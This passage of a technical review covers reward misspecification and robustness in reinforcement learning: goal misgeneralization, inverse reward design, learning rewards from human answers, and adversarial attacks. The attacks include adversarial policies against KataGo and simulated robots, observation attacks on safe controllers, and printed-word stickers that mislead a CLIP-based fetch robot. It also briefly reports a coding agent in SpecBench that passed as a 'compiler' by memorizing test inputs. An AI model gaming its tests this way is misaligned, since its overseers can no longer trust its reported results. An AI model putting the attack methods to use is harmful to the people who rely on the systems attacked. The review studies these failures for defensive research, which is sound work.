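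Changing the coin's value could not have prevented this, because reaching the coin and reaching the end always happened together in the training levels. Whether the reward was 10 points or 1,000, giving it for the coin would have produced the same return in every training episode as giving it for the end, so the policy could not learn from the data which goal the designers meant. **Repairing only the reward therefore fails when the policy has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.** The designers also have to retrain the policy in situations where the two goals conflict, or use a system that makes new plans from the reward.

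A few such situations in training can be enough to reduce misgeneralization, which fell greatly when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original failure and finds that spreading the coins over the last 20 percent of each level also fixes it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent generalized to the coin after further learning in the test levels without any reward information, so it needed only experience of the new setting.

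Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why training may not correct a wrong goal if it rarely conflicts with the intended one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals conflict in a fraction α of training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible return can therefore accept that policy whenever α ≤ ε, for example when 1 percent of levels have conflicts and the tolerance is 2 percent. In their experiments, a mouse trained to find cheese that usually lay in one corner kept going to the corner unless at least about 10 percent of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the misleading cue was a dish instead of a corner, about 1 percent was enough.

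One remedy is to train more often on levels where the policy's regret is high. In the corner task, every version of this method succeeded when only 1 percent of levels were conflicting. In a harder task with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret poorly.

The method also requires the reward to be correct in the rare levels. If the delivery robot's reward has no water term, taking the flooded underpass scores −6, the best available score, so its regret is 0 and the method would not prioritize floods in training. Someone would have to add the water term before the method could fix the policy.

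Two 2026 papers extend the question to other agents and training histories. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that a language model always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door, but was also drawn to goal-like objects that served no purpose. The paper suggests that the model associated keys with progress in games. If so, some of its misleading cues came from earlier training that the gridworld's designers did not control. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* trains agents on one goal object, or on two in succession, and records which of two objects they choose in unfamiliar environments. It aims to predict such choices from an agent's training history.

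### What gridworlds and games can show

Moving one coin in a game was enough to refute the claim that a correct reward guarantees correct behavior. Small simulated worlds suit this kind of test because researchers know the intended reward and can change one feature at a time. They are much less useful for estimating how often failures will happen elsewhere. Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed proxy rewards, so their five failures out of nine are not an estimate of the failure rate among rewards that engineers intend to be correct. The share of unusual levels needed to teach the right goal ranged from about 1 to 10 percent across similar mazes and games, and a delivery company can't use these figures to decide how many flooded streets to include in training.

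A score can also reflect something other than what the test is meant to measure. One of Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds tests whether an agent lets people interrupt it. A model got a nearly perfect hidden score there because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it. Another gridworld is meant to test a change in the position of lava. Several models scored far below zero there, but they had not trained on the original layout, so their scores reflect trouble with navigation as well as any effect of the change. After training, all four sizes of a smaller model did well.

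A game gives direct evidence of how a system will perform in use when playing it is the system's real job, as with Go-playing programs. For other systems, the designers of a test have to know what to leave out of training. In the gridworld Lavaland, for example, the designers chose lava as the terrain that appears only after training. Coding tests come closer to actual use, since an agent could submit the same program to a customer. In SpecBench, one agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorized test inputs. The hidden tests could expose it because the specification already defined what a compiler should do with other programs, whereas a robot's designers have no comparable specification for every street.

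## Experiments that infer the intended reward again

The delivery robot's engineers had only dry streets in mind when they wrote its reward, so the robot should not infer from the missing water term that they don't mind water. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns this idea into a method that treats the written reward as evidence and computes which intentions would have led a competent designer to write it for the training world.

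### From the written reward to a set of candidates

The method assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes on the road and contact with water. Let *w̃* be the weights the designer wrote, *w*\* the intended weights, and *M̃* the training world. The central assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it produces good behavior in the training world, as judged by the intended reward:

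$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ lists the average feature totals of a robot that plans with *w̃* in the training world, and β expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate *w* after seeing the proxy:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_{v})\,dv$$

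*P*(*w*) is the candidate's prior probability. The normalizing constant $\tilde Z(w)$ sums how well each proxy *v* that the designer could have written would have scored under *w*.

Suppose β = 1 and the designer had only two proxies to choose from. She chose the one that sends the robot through the dry underpass in 6 minutes over the one that sends it across the bridge in 9. If she intended to deduct 1 point per minute, the probability of that choice is $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-9})$, or about 0.95. If she intended to add 1 point per minute, it is $e^{6}/(e^{6}+e^{9})$, or about 0.05. Without the normalizing constant, the second intention would look about 160,000 times as likely as the first, only because it gives every trip a higher score.

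Three candidates might all deduct 1 point per minute but assign −100, 0 and +100 points to water. No route in the dry city touches water, so the proxy is equally likely under all three. The robot has learned that its designers want short trips, but it has learned nothing about what they think of water. The theorems on transfer describe this ambiguity, but here the robot can take it into account.

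The normalizing constant is hard to compute because it requires solving a planning problem for every proxy in the integral. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies, plans with each, and adds up the results. The other replaces the integral over proxies with one over paths. In effect, the robot plans with the proxy in the training world, treats the resulting behavior as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and runs inverse reinforcement learning.

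The robot still needs a way to act on its uncertainty. If the three candidates are equally likely, the average value of water is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward drives into the flooded underpass as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample candidates from the posterior and plan for the worst of them. The underpass is then worth −106 and the bridge −9, so the robot takes the bridge. The inference produces the candidate that penalizes water, but only if water is among the features.

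### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The intended reward favors reaching a target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. Training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. Test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava, and the simulated designer had not considered lava. The researchers measured the share of test runs in which the robot touched lava.

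In the easiest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that agreed throughout training, but on lava one indicated grass and the other a target. In both versions, inferring the intended reward and planning for the worst case kept the robot off the lava more reliably than optimizing the proxy reward as written.

A harder version of the experiment had no lava indicator. Each cell produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the designer wanted to give 1 point for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of these three terrains, inference worked about as well as it had with indicators. When the designer trained a classifier to label the terrain and assigned the points to its labels, every method did worse. The classifier had a good chance of labeling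 at least one lava cell as a target, and accounting for uncertainty about the reward was less effective against this perception error.

The robot also did substantially better when it picked a new worst-case candidate at each step than when it picked one for the whole path. Suppose a path crosses mud and water, both unknown, and the robot has sampled two candidates. One gives mud −100 and water +100, and the other gives the reverse. Over the whole path, both candidates total 0, so the path looks harmless. Taking the worst candidate at each step gives −200. Choosing one candidate for the whole path works only if a single sample assigns low reward to every unknown terrain.

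As in other max-min planning, the result also depends on where the reward's zero point is set. If the designers encode the features so that one action always has a value of 0, the robot takes any other action only when every candidate reward function rates it above 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points: the starting state, the average features of the training behavior, and the other paths available. The training average worked best. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant the robot could usually find a path like those in training. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

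A robot that plans this way avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designers would like, such as a pot of gold. The method also fails if no candidate comes close to the intended reward. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of the three would be unlikely to express what the designer wants. The model of the designer also allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones, such as always underestimating some danger.

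### Combining rewards that conflict

Engineers can supply more evidence by writing a separate reward for each training world. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats these rewards as independent observations of a single intended reward and multiplies their likelihoods. A reward written for a street with a flooded underpass would rule out candidate rewards that ignore water. Engineers would not have to find one set of weights that works on every street.

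Multiplying the reward distributions inferred from different sources can fail when the sources disagree. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Learning from her words gives high confidence that she prefers toast, while learning from her choices gives high confidence that she prefers cake, so at least one method rests on a bad assumption. Every candidate reward is then very unlikely under one distribution or the other, so the normalized product is likely to be meaningless.

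Their alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), draws a random fraction *b* and simulates a set of trips, with an agent pursuing the first reward in a fraction *b* of them and the second reward in the rest. It then infers one reward that explains the whole set. Repeating this gives a distribution over rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that an agent following any reward in the distribution does at least as well, by the true reward, as it would by following the worse of the two input rewards. The proof covers only the environment in which MIRD simulated the trips, not a new one.

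MIRD can also miss the true reward when its sources are wrong about different things. Suppose the engineers' reward deducts 1 point per minute and 100 for water, while a hospital's reward, learned in a dry season, deducts 40 points per minute and nothing for water. For a blood delivery in wet weather, the right reward deducts 40 points per minute and 100 for water. A variant called MIRD-IF also simulates agents that pursue such feature-by-feature mixtures. But all of these agents would take the underpass on dry streets, so their behavior differs only if the simulation includes a flood.

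A distribution that covers more possible rewards is less useful for choosing actions. In a gridworld kitchen, an agent could turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. One input reward gave 3 points for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. The agent penalized actions that would prevent it from pursuing a plausible reward later. With MIRD it made dough, since neither input reward would have led to pasta. With MIRD-IF it left the flour alone in case pasta was the real goal. Either choice can be right, depending on whether the designers trust what the two sources agree on. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider it crucial that a distribution used in a new environment contain the true reward, which favors MIRD-IF.

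### Keeping the weights and translating the world

A robot can also keep its learned reward and change how it describes new situations. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, do this with a language model. The model first compares a person's demonstrations with ordinary movements, such as shortest paths, and writes down the likely intent, for instance "pack art supplies". In a new scene, it matches each unfamiliar object to a training object that plays the same part in that intent, or labels it a distractor. The robot then scores the translated scene with its old reward:

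$$\tilde R(\xi' \mid \hat\omega) = R_\theta\big(f_{\hat\omega}(\xi')\big)$$

Here ξ′ is the new trajectory, $\hat\omega$ the inferred intent, $f_{\hat\omega}$ the translation, and $R_\theta$ the unchanged reward. If the person packed a paintbrush in training, molding clay now counts as a paintbrush and a toothbrush as a distractor.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on a simulated robot arm with more than 50 objects. The four tasks were carrying a mug without endangering things that water would damage, sweeping paper items away from a spill, packing a backpack, and storing things in a drawer. Each of the last two had two possible intents, such as storing valuables or storing electronics. The baselines matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or with the same language model but without an inferred intent. The researchers measured how often the translated reward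 scored the preferred trajectory in a pair higher. GIFT beat the next best method by 20 percent on the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7 percent on the other two. In trials with a physical arm, it correctly favored packing molding clay and storing a phone.

The gains were larger on tasks where the same objects could belong together for different reasons, which is where knowing the intent should help most. However, the experiments gave the language model error-free object names, and a robot's own recognition system would make mistakes. Amin and colleagues also prove a bound on the translation error, and this bound grows as new states become less similar to their matches. Their implementation only decides whether two objects match, rather than how similar they are, so the bound is a rough guide to its error.

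Under inverse reward design, a robot that plans for the worst candidate reward avoids lava because it has no evidence about lava. GIFT instead has to match lava to something from training or treat it as a distractor. If the training scenes contained nothing that the person avoided for a similar reason, the old reward has no penalty to transfer. GIFT also doesn't abstain or ask the user when the language model is unsure, though Amin and colleagues suggest further questions to the user as future work.

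### Asking a person

An answer from a person can replace some of this caution. Most methods choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights:

$$I = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\big[H(w \mid \text{answer})\big]$$

*H* is entropy, measured in bits. With three equally likely values for water (−100, 0 and +100), it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Suppose the robot asks whether its designer prefers the underpass or the bridge. On a dry day, all three candidates predict the same answer, so the robot would learn nothing from asking. On a wet day, "the bridge" would leave only the −100 candidate, while "the underpass" would leave the other two, with 1 bit of uncertainty. The expected gain is 1.58 − ⅔ × 1, or about 0.92 bits. A good question therefore often has to involve conditions the robot has not yet encountered.

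*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) keeps the training environment fixed and varies the set of rewards the designer chooses from. A single written reward reveals only which behavior the designer considers best in that environment. In the paper's example, Alice's flight-booking assistant picks the right flight in training, so she never notices that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. The method makes her choose between two rewards that would each book a flight she doesn't want, one of them overnight, and her choice reveals the missing preference. In experiments where simulated users gave all the answers, even randomly chosen small sets of rewards led to better behavior in new environments than plain inverse reward design after as few as five questions.

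*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) varies the environment instead. The system proposes a traffic scene, the designer revises the reward to suit it, and the system treats each revision as new evidence about the intended reward. Robotics experts used it to design rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. Their rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than rewards revised on random scenes or on scenes crowded with vehicles and obstacles. Some of the most useful scenes looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other cars.

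In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also search for informative environments, but they ask people only which of two paths they prefer. One task was choosing a delivery robot's route over paved, grass, asphalt and concrete surfaces. In simulation, the correlation between learned and true rewards passed 0.95 within 4 questions in a moon-landing game and within 10 in a tabletop task. The delivery task took about 16 questions, and the correlation ended at 0.906. With real people and six questions, the median correlation on the tabletop task was 0.97, compared with 0.75 for a method that used random environments, but this difference was not statistically significant. On the delivery task, the medians were 0.78 for CRED and 0.57 for the random-environment method.

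Robots can also find out where their teachers were inattentive. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) reason that a feature someone cares about varies little across their demonstrations, so they may have overlooked one that varies widely. The robot names that feature and asks for more demonstrations. In tests with a physical arm carrying a mug, requests that named the feature raised the learned reward's score by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of the test trajectories. Requests without an explanation lowered the score by 0.018, and requests made after showing people what the robot had learned lowered it by 0.016. The effects are small, but they suggest that collecting more data does not help if people repeat the same oversight.

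A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two trajectories. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. In simulation, this improved on standard questioning by 13.0 percent after 5 questions and 11.3 percent after 10. In the user study, telling people which feature to consider helped further. But in simulations with one neglected feature, continuing to direct attention to it eventually made the reward worse, because the answers did not show how to weigh it against the others.

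| Test | What the person provides | Amount | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindermann and colleagues | A choice among reward functions | 20 questions per experiment | Simulated users |
| He and Dragan | A reward revised for a new scene | 4 rounds per method | 14 robotics experts |
| Tung and colleagues | A choice between two paths | 6 questions per task | 25 people |
| Merker and colleagues, *Robots That Know What to Ask* | A demonstration | 3 per task | 12 people |
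| Merker and colleagues, *Asking Smarter Questions* | A choice between two trajectories | 10 questions per task | 12 people |

The counts are of different kinds of input, so they can't be compared directly. A choice between two options yields at most 1 bit, so ten choices can single out one candidate among at most 1,024. A demonstration or a revised reward can convey much more, but it also takes more work. In a comparison of separate groups, people rated the physical demand of answering questions at 3.8 and of guiding the arm by hand at 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 for answering questions and 24.2 for guiding the arm, a difference that was not statistically significant.

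In the three studies with ordinary participants, the researchers told them what the robot should achieve, which made it possible to score the results. The studies therefore measure how well a robot recovers a goal that people already have clearly in mind. Because the robot learns from so few answers, each one also has a large influence on the reward it infers. Tung and colleagues suspect that a few poor results came from participants who ignored the instructions. An adversary who could answer in the designers' place would need only a handful of replies to distort the inferred reward.

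All these methods start from a list of features. If water is not on the delivery robot's list, no choice between paths can give it a weight. Asking Smarter Questions uses a language model to identify irrelevant features, so if the model labeled water irrelevant in a dry city, the robot would start with a strong prior that water doesn't matter. With He and Dragan's method, a designer who watches the robot drive into a simulated flood can add the missing feature, and the system then reinterprets all the earlier rewards with the longer list. But the flood has to be among the scenes the system can propose. He and Dragan warn that a robot can still fail in unanticipated ways when the world it enters differs drastically from those its designers could simulate.

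## Experiments with adversaries inside the environment

An adversary can search for situations in which a system fails that its designers may have missed. In the following experiments, researchers leave the reward unchanged and train an opponent to make the system fail, either by acting in the same environment or by altering what the system observes. When the reward is correct, the results show how much it protects the system.

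### Training against a disturbing force

Robots trained in a simulator often fail on real floors, where mass and friction differ. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, treat such differences as extra forces. Suppose a robot of mass *m* carries an extra load Δ*m*. Its motor force *F* and acceleration *a* satisfy

$$(m+\Delta m)\,a = F \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m\,a = F - \Delta m\,a$$

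A robot that carries an extra 10 kilograms and accelerates at 1 meter per second squared moves as if it were unloaded and pulled back with a force of 10 newtons. A robot that has learned to cope with such pulls should also cope with the load.

The method trains two policies. The protagonist controls the robot, while the adversary applies forces to chosen points, such as the feet. Both observe the state, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. Training alternates between improving the protagonist against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed protagonist. This approximates the max-min problem of robust MDPs, with a limit on the adversary's force in place of an uncertainty set.

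Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five simulated bodies. On the four harder tasks, their method earned a higher average reward than standard training, even without disturbances. Its policies also performed better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the floor. The best single policies improved less consistently. For a two-legged walker, the best score rose from 5,418 to 5,854, but for a one-legged hopper it fell slightly, from 3,614 to 3,590. On the hopper, the method mainly reduced the number of bad training runs.

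Designers have to choose where the adversary pushes and how hard. A very strong adversary makes learning unstable or the task impossible, while one with no strength leaves ordinary training unchanged. The method does not cover changes that do not act like forces, such as a fogged camera. The protagonist can also overfit to one opponent, a risk that *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) addresses by training against many. Pinto and colleagues tested their policies only in simulation, and the adversaries in their tests resembled those in training.

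### Opponents that win by odd behavior

Most attackers can't push a robot's joints or edit its sensor data, but they can walk in front of it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied this kind of attack in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using simulated contests between two robots. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. The researchers then stopped each victim's training and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps. The adversary could observe the victim's actions but had no access to its network.

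Freezing the victim makes the attack much easier. A victim that no longer learns is part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker only has to solve an ordinary MDP. Gleave and colleagues consider a frozen victim realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a policy and then freeze it.

In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker stayed on the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker by replacing its position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position.

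| Blocker | Wins when the runner can see it | Wins when the runner cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | about 1% |

The adversary therefore won through what the runner saw rather than by blocking its way. The runner's observations were accurate and its reward for reaching the line was correct, so the fault was in the policy. Unfamiliar behavior alone does not explain the result, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of games. Hiding the opponent from the runner is not a general fix, because it made the runner worse against normal blockers.

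The attack was weaker when the adversary had less freedom. In a sumo contest where falling means losing, the adversary learned to kneel. One victim fell over in 88 percent of matches while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse than normal opponents against two other victims. It also won much less often when both robots had simpler, four-legged bodies, which gave the victim fewer joint positions to observe.

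Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate to around 10 percent. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. The new adversary lay down and tripped the runner, so the retraining had apparently stopped the runner from collapsing at the sight of an opponent but left another weakness.

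### KataGo and a correct objective

The humanoids were not expert players, so greater skill might have protected them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* using KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search per move is measured in visits, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

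The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, and won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo used no search. A handwritten rule against early passing stopped this attack in all 1,000 test games and barely affected KataGo's strength. The researchers then attacked the program with the rule in place and found that it misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a ring, which lets the adversary capture them. This "cyclic" attack won 97 percent of games against the original program at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72 percent at 10 million visits, which would take KataGo more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

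The cyclic adversary loses to human amateurs, so it is not a strong Go player. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and used it without computer help to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo trains to win, which is what its designers want, so the failure did not come from a gap between the proxy and the intended reward. But an objective only defines which outcomes are good, and the program still has to learn which positions lead to them. KataGo learns this by playing against itself. Suppose that a ring decides one such game in 100,000 and KataGo misjudges every ring. Correcting the error would change the result of at most 0.001 percent of its training games, so self-play provides very little training signal for correcting it. An opponent who can create a ring in every game can use the same error to beat KataGo almost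 every time.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the same kind of argument about rare training levels, but here an adversary decides how often the rare case occurs. In games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A larger reward for winning would not have helped, just as a more valuable coin would not have helped in CoinRun.

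In theory, an idealized form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so a correct objective would be enough. Wang and colleagues' results show that real training can produce a superhuman player whose strategy is still far from unexploitable.

### Three defenses for Go programs

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the patched networks, it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

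Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own training on attack positions, which had more than doubled by then. The second was nine rounds of further training for a KataGo network, each against a newly improved attacker. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from how KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighborhoods of the board.

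All three defenses failed against newly trained attackers, whose highest reported win rates were 92, 90 and 78 percent respectively. These rates depend heavily on how much the defender searches. The table gives results with known search budgets, including one from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the work.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
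| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

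The defenses made attacks harder. After nine rounds, for example, one attacker that beat the program at 512 visits almost never beat it at 4,096. But the attacker from the final round still used only 26 percent as much computing power as the program it attacked, and the separately trained one used less than 5 percent.

Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, but the defense does not generalize to new ones. Most of the new attacks differed from the old ones in details, such as the size of the ring or the stones inside it, that a human player handles easily. KataGo's developer agrees in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the later variants are still cyclic attacks. The "gift" attack is different, because it leads KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit.

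Attacking a frozen policy is an ordinary learning problem, so one possible defense is to keep updating the policy while attackers train against it. But developers freeze a policy so that the version in use is the one they tested, and a policy that keeps changing would need constant retesting.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Go champion Ke Jie said in August 2026 that people can now beat top programs by playing deliberately weak, messy moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. He made this remark on a livestream, not after a controlled test. PC Gamer also ran the headline *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, but a series win alone does not show that an engine has the cyclic weakness.

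Repeated rounds of attack and defense have also had mixed results outside Go. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) put a driving system and a humanoid robot through eight rounds. New countermeasures undid some of the attackers' gains, but in the middle rounds the attackers began to target the defenses themselves, and some failures persisted. The study ran the experiment only once per platform, so it can't show how typical this pattern is.

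### A bystander that causes the failure

In all these contests, the adversary is the victim's opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead train a neutral third party that takes no part in the victim's task. It can affect the victim only through their shared environment, much as a pedestrian can obstruct a robotaxi.

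The attacker does not know the victims' reward, so it can't reverse the sign. Peng and colleagues instead reward it for two visible signs of failure, damage to the victims and delay in their task. Since the attacker sees only part of the world, a second network estimates this reward from the attacker's sequence of observations. The neutral agents cut the victims' win rates by 87 to 96 percent on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II. In a driving simulator, the reductions were 80 percent on a highway and 40 percent at an intersection. The attack worked better with more neutral agents and on harder tasks.

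These figures measure how much harm a bystander can do, but not how much of it a better policy could avoid. If a car blocks every lane, no driver gets through. Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games for a related reason, which is that even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity such as driving. In their hidden-opponent test, the runner reached the line 99 percent of the time, which showed that it could have won. A similar comparison for driving would need a policy that copes with the same bystander.

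### A safety budget under attack

Some controllers are trained with a limit on safety violations as well as a reward. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* tests whether such a limit holds when an attacker slightly alters the controller's observations. The attacker never queries the controller or sees its network. It learns from 20 recordings of safe behavior and its own practice in a similar environment, then uses what it learned to choose misleading changes.

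In a simulated driving task on a straight course, the average number of violations rose from 0.1 to 257 per 300-step episode under the largest changes tested. In another driving simulator, violations rose from almost none to about 12 per episode while the task reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7, so the reward was a poor warning sign. A company that monitored only on-time deliveries could miss such an attack.

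The researchers also tested a small physical car on an indoor track. The training target allowed its controller to exceed the speed limit of 0.36 meters per second on at most 5 percent of steps, and in normal driving it did so on 4.2 percent. Under attack, the car left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and in all 5 runs with random changes of the same maximum size as the attack's.

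The average cost per run under attack was 65.2 percent, which counts speeding, sharp turns and every step that the car could not drive after leaving the track. The median run under attack lasted 93 of 300 steps, and the undriven steps alone give a run of that length a cost of (300 − 93)/300 = 69 percent. The attacker changed the processed observations inside the car's software, so the test does not show that someone could get the same result by placing objects in front of the camera.

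The car could meet its limit in normal driving and still fail under attack because the limit applies to an average. Suppose that misleading observations occur on a fraction *q* of steps, and that the controller speeds on all of those steps but on only 4.2 percent of the others. Its overall violation rate is

$$0.042\,(1-q) + 1 \times q$$

If such observations arise by chance on 0.1 percent of training steps, the rate is about 4.3 percent, well within the budget. An attacker who produces them at every step raises the rate to 100 percent. Training never required the controller to behave safely on every observation, and a controller that already meets its budget gains nothing by becoming safer in rare cases. The car's limit also applied to speed, while the reward dealt with leaving the track, so even a controller that never exceeded the speed limit could have steered off the track.

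A margin can help. Some simulated cars that drove more slowly than the others had no violations under small and medium attacks, and 29 to 68 per episode under the largest. The study also compared controllers with different training, at a medium attack strength:

| Training | Violations per episode, circling car | Violations per episode, drone on a straight course |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety training | 97 | 66 |
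| Training with altered observations (three versions) | 65 to 72 | 108 to 259 |
| Penalty for reacting strongly to small changes in observations | 1 to 56 (three versions) | 0 to 29 (two versions) |

Training with altered observations helped the car a little and left the drone worse off. This training worked well against random changes to the car's observations, so a test with random noise would have made it look more effective than it was. The penalty was more effective, but it cut the drone's reward in normal flight from 1,137 to 553. Each version of the training produced only one controller per task, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

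### When the goal is given in words

A household robot that receives its goal as a phrase, such as "bring the cup", must decide which object the phrase refers to. Many robots use a model such as CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. Such models also respond to writing in the image, so a printed word attached to an object can affect the score more than the object's appearance.

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested this weakness with a simulated robot that fetches objects in furnished homes. They placed stickers with the name of the requested object along the robot's route. The robot took the wrong thing in 40 of 59 episodes and delivered it to the destination in 7 of them. It usually picked up the sticker itself, but in three cases it took a knife in front of the sticker.

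The 59 episodes came from a set of 1,199. In the others, the robot had failed before the final step even without stickers, so those episodes could not isolate the effect of the attack. The researchers also added CLIP to the robot, because its original object detector does not respond to printed words. The result shows what can happen in robots with this design, but it does not measure how often household robots fail.

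A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem. The researchers set the threshold at 0.28 because the requested objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. But a sticker with the right word can score in the same range as the requested object, so a threshold high enough to reject the sticker would also reject the object.

The instruction was correct, but the perception system failed, and the error lasted because the robot stored the false label in its map and later used it without checking. In *SoK*, a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots built on large AI models, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise stress that a fault in one component can spread to others. Iranmanesh and Liu propose, but did not test, confirming labels from several angles, treating printed text as suspect, and checking the object again just before grasping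 it. The last measure might not work alone, since the sticker was still in view when the robot reached for the object and could fool the same classifier again.

A goal stated in words also makes the reward depend on perception. If the same classifier were used to check whether the robot had delivered a cup, it could score the sticker as a success, and further training on that score would reinforce the mistake.

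### What adversarial training can repair

Adversarial training suits failures that already lower the reward. KataGo loses the game when it loses a ring of stones, and the runner loses when it falls, so a training adversary can find these cases and the existing reward penalizes the victim for them. The repair may be narrow, but it requires no change to the objective.

Neither Abdel Sadek and colleagues' regret-based training nor an adversary that reverses the victim's reward can reveal a term missing from the reward. If the delivery robot's reward has no water term, flooding the underpass gains the adversary nothing. Parking a van there forces the robot over the bridge, which gains the adversary 3 points. Training would teach the robot to avoid vans, but it would still drive into water. Once engineers add the 100-point penalty, flooding becomes the adversary's best move, and the robot can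 learn to avoid the flooded underpass.

Even with the water term, an adversary can exploit how the reward weighs delay against driving through water. Suppose the underpass is flooded and someone blocks the bridge for two hours. Waiting and then taking the bridge scores −120 − 9 = −129, while driving through the water scores −106. A robot that plans perfectly enters the water, so more training cannot help. If the designers want it to wait, they have to raise the water penalty, forbid driving through water, or give the robot another option, such as calling for help.

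Engineers can also borrow an idea from Peng and colleagues and reward the training adversary for causing visible damage rather than for lowering the robot's score. Such an adversary would flood the underpass even if the robot's reward ignored water. This would reveal that the reward lacks a term for water, but engineers would still have to add it.

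## Learned reward models under optimization and attack

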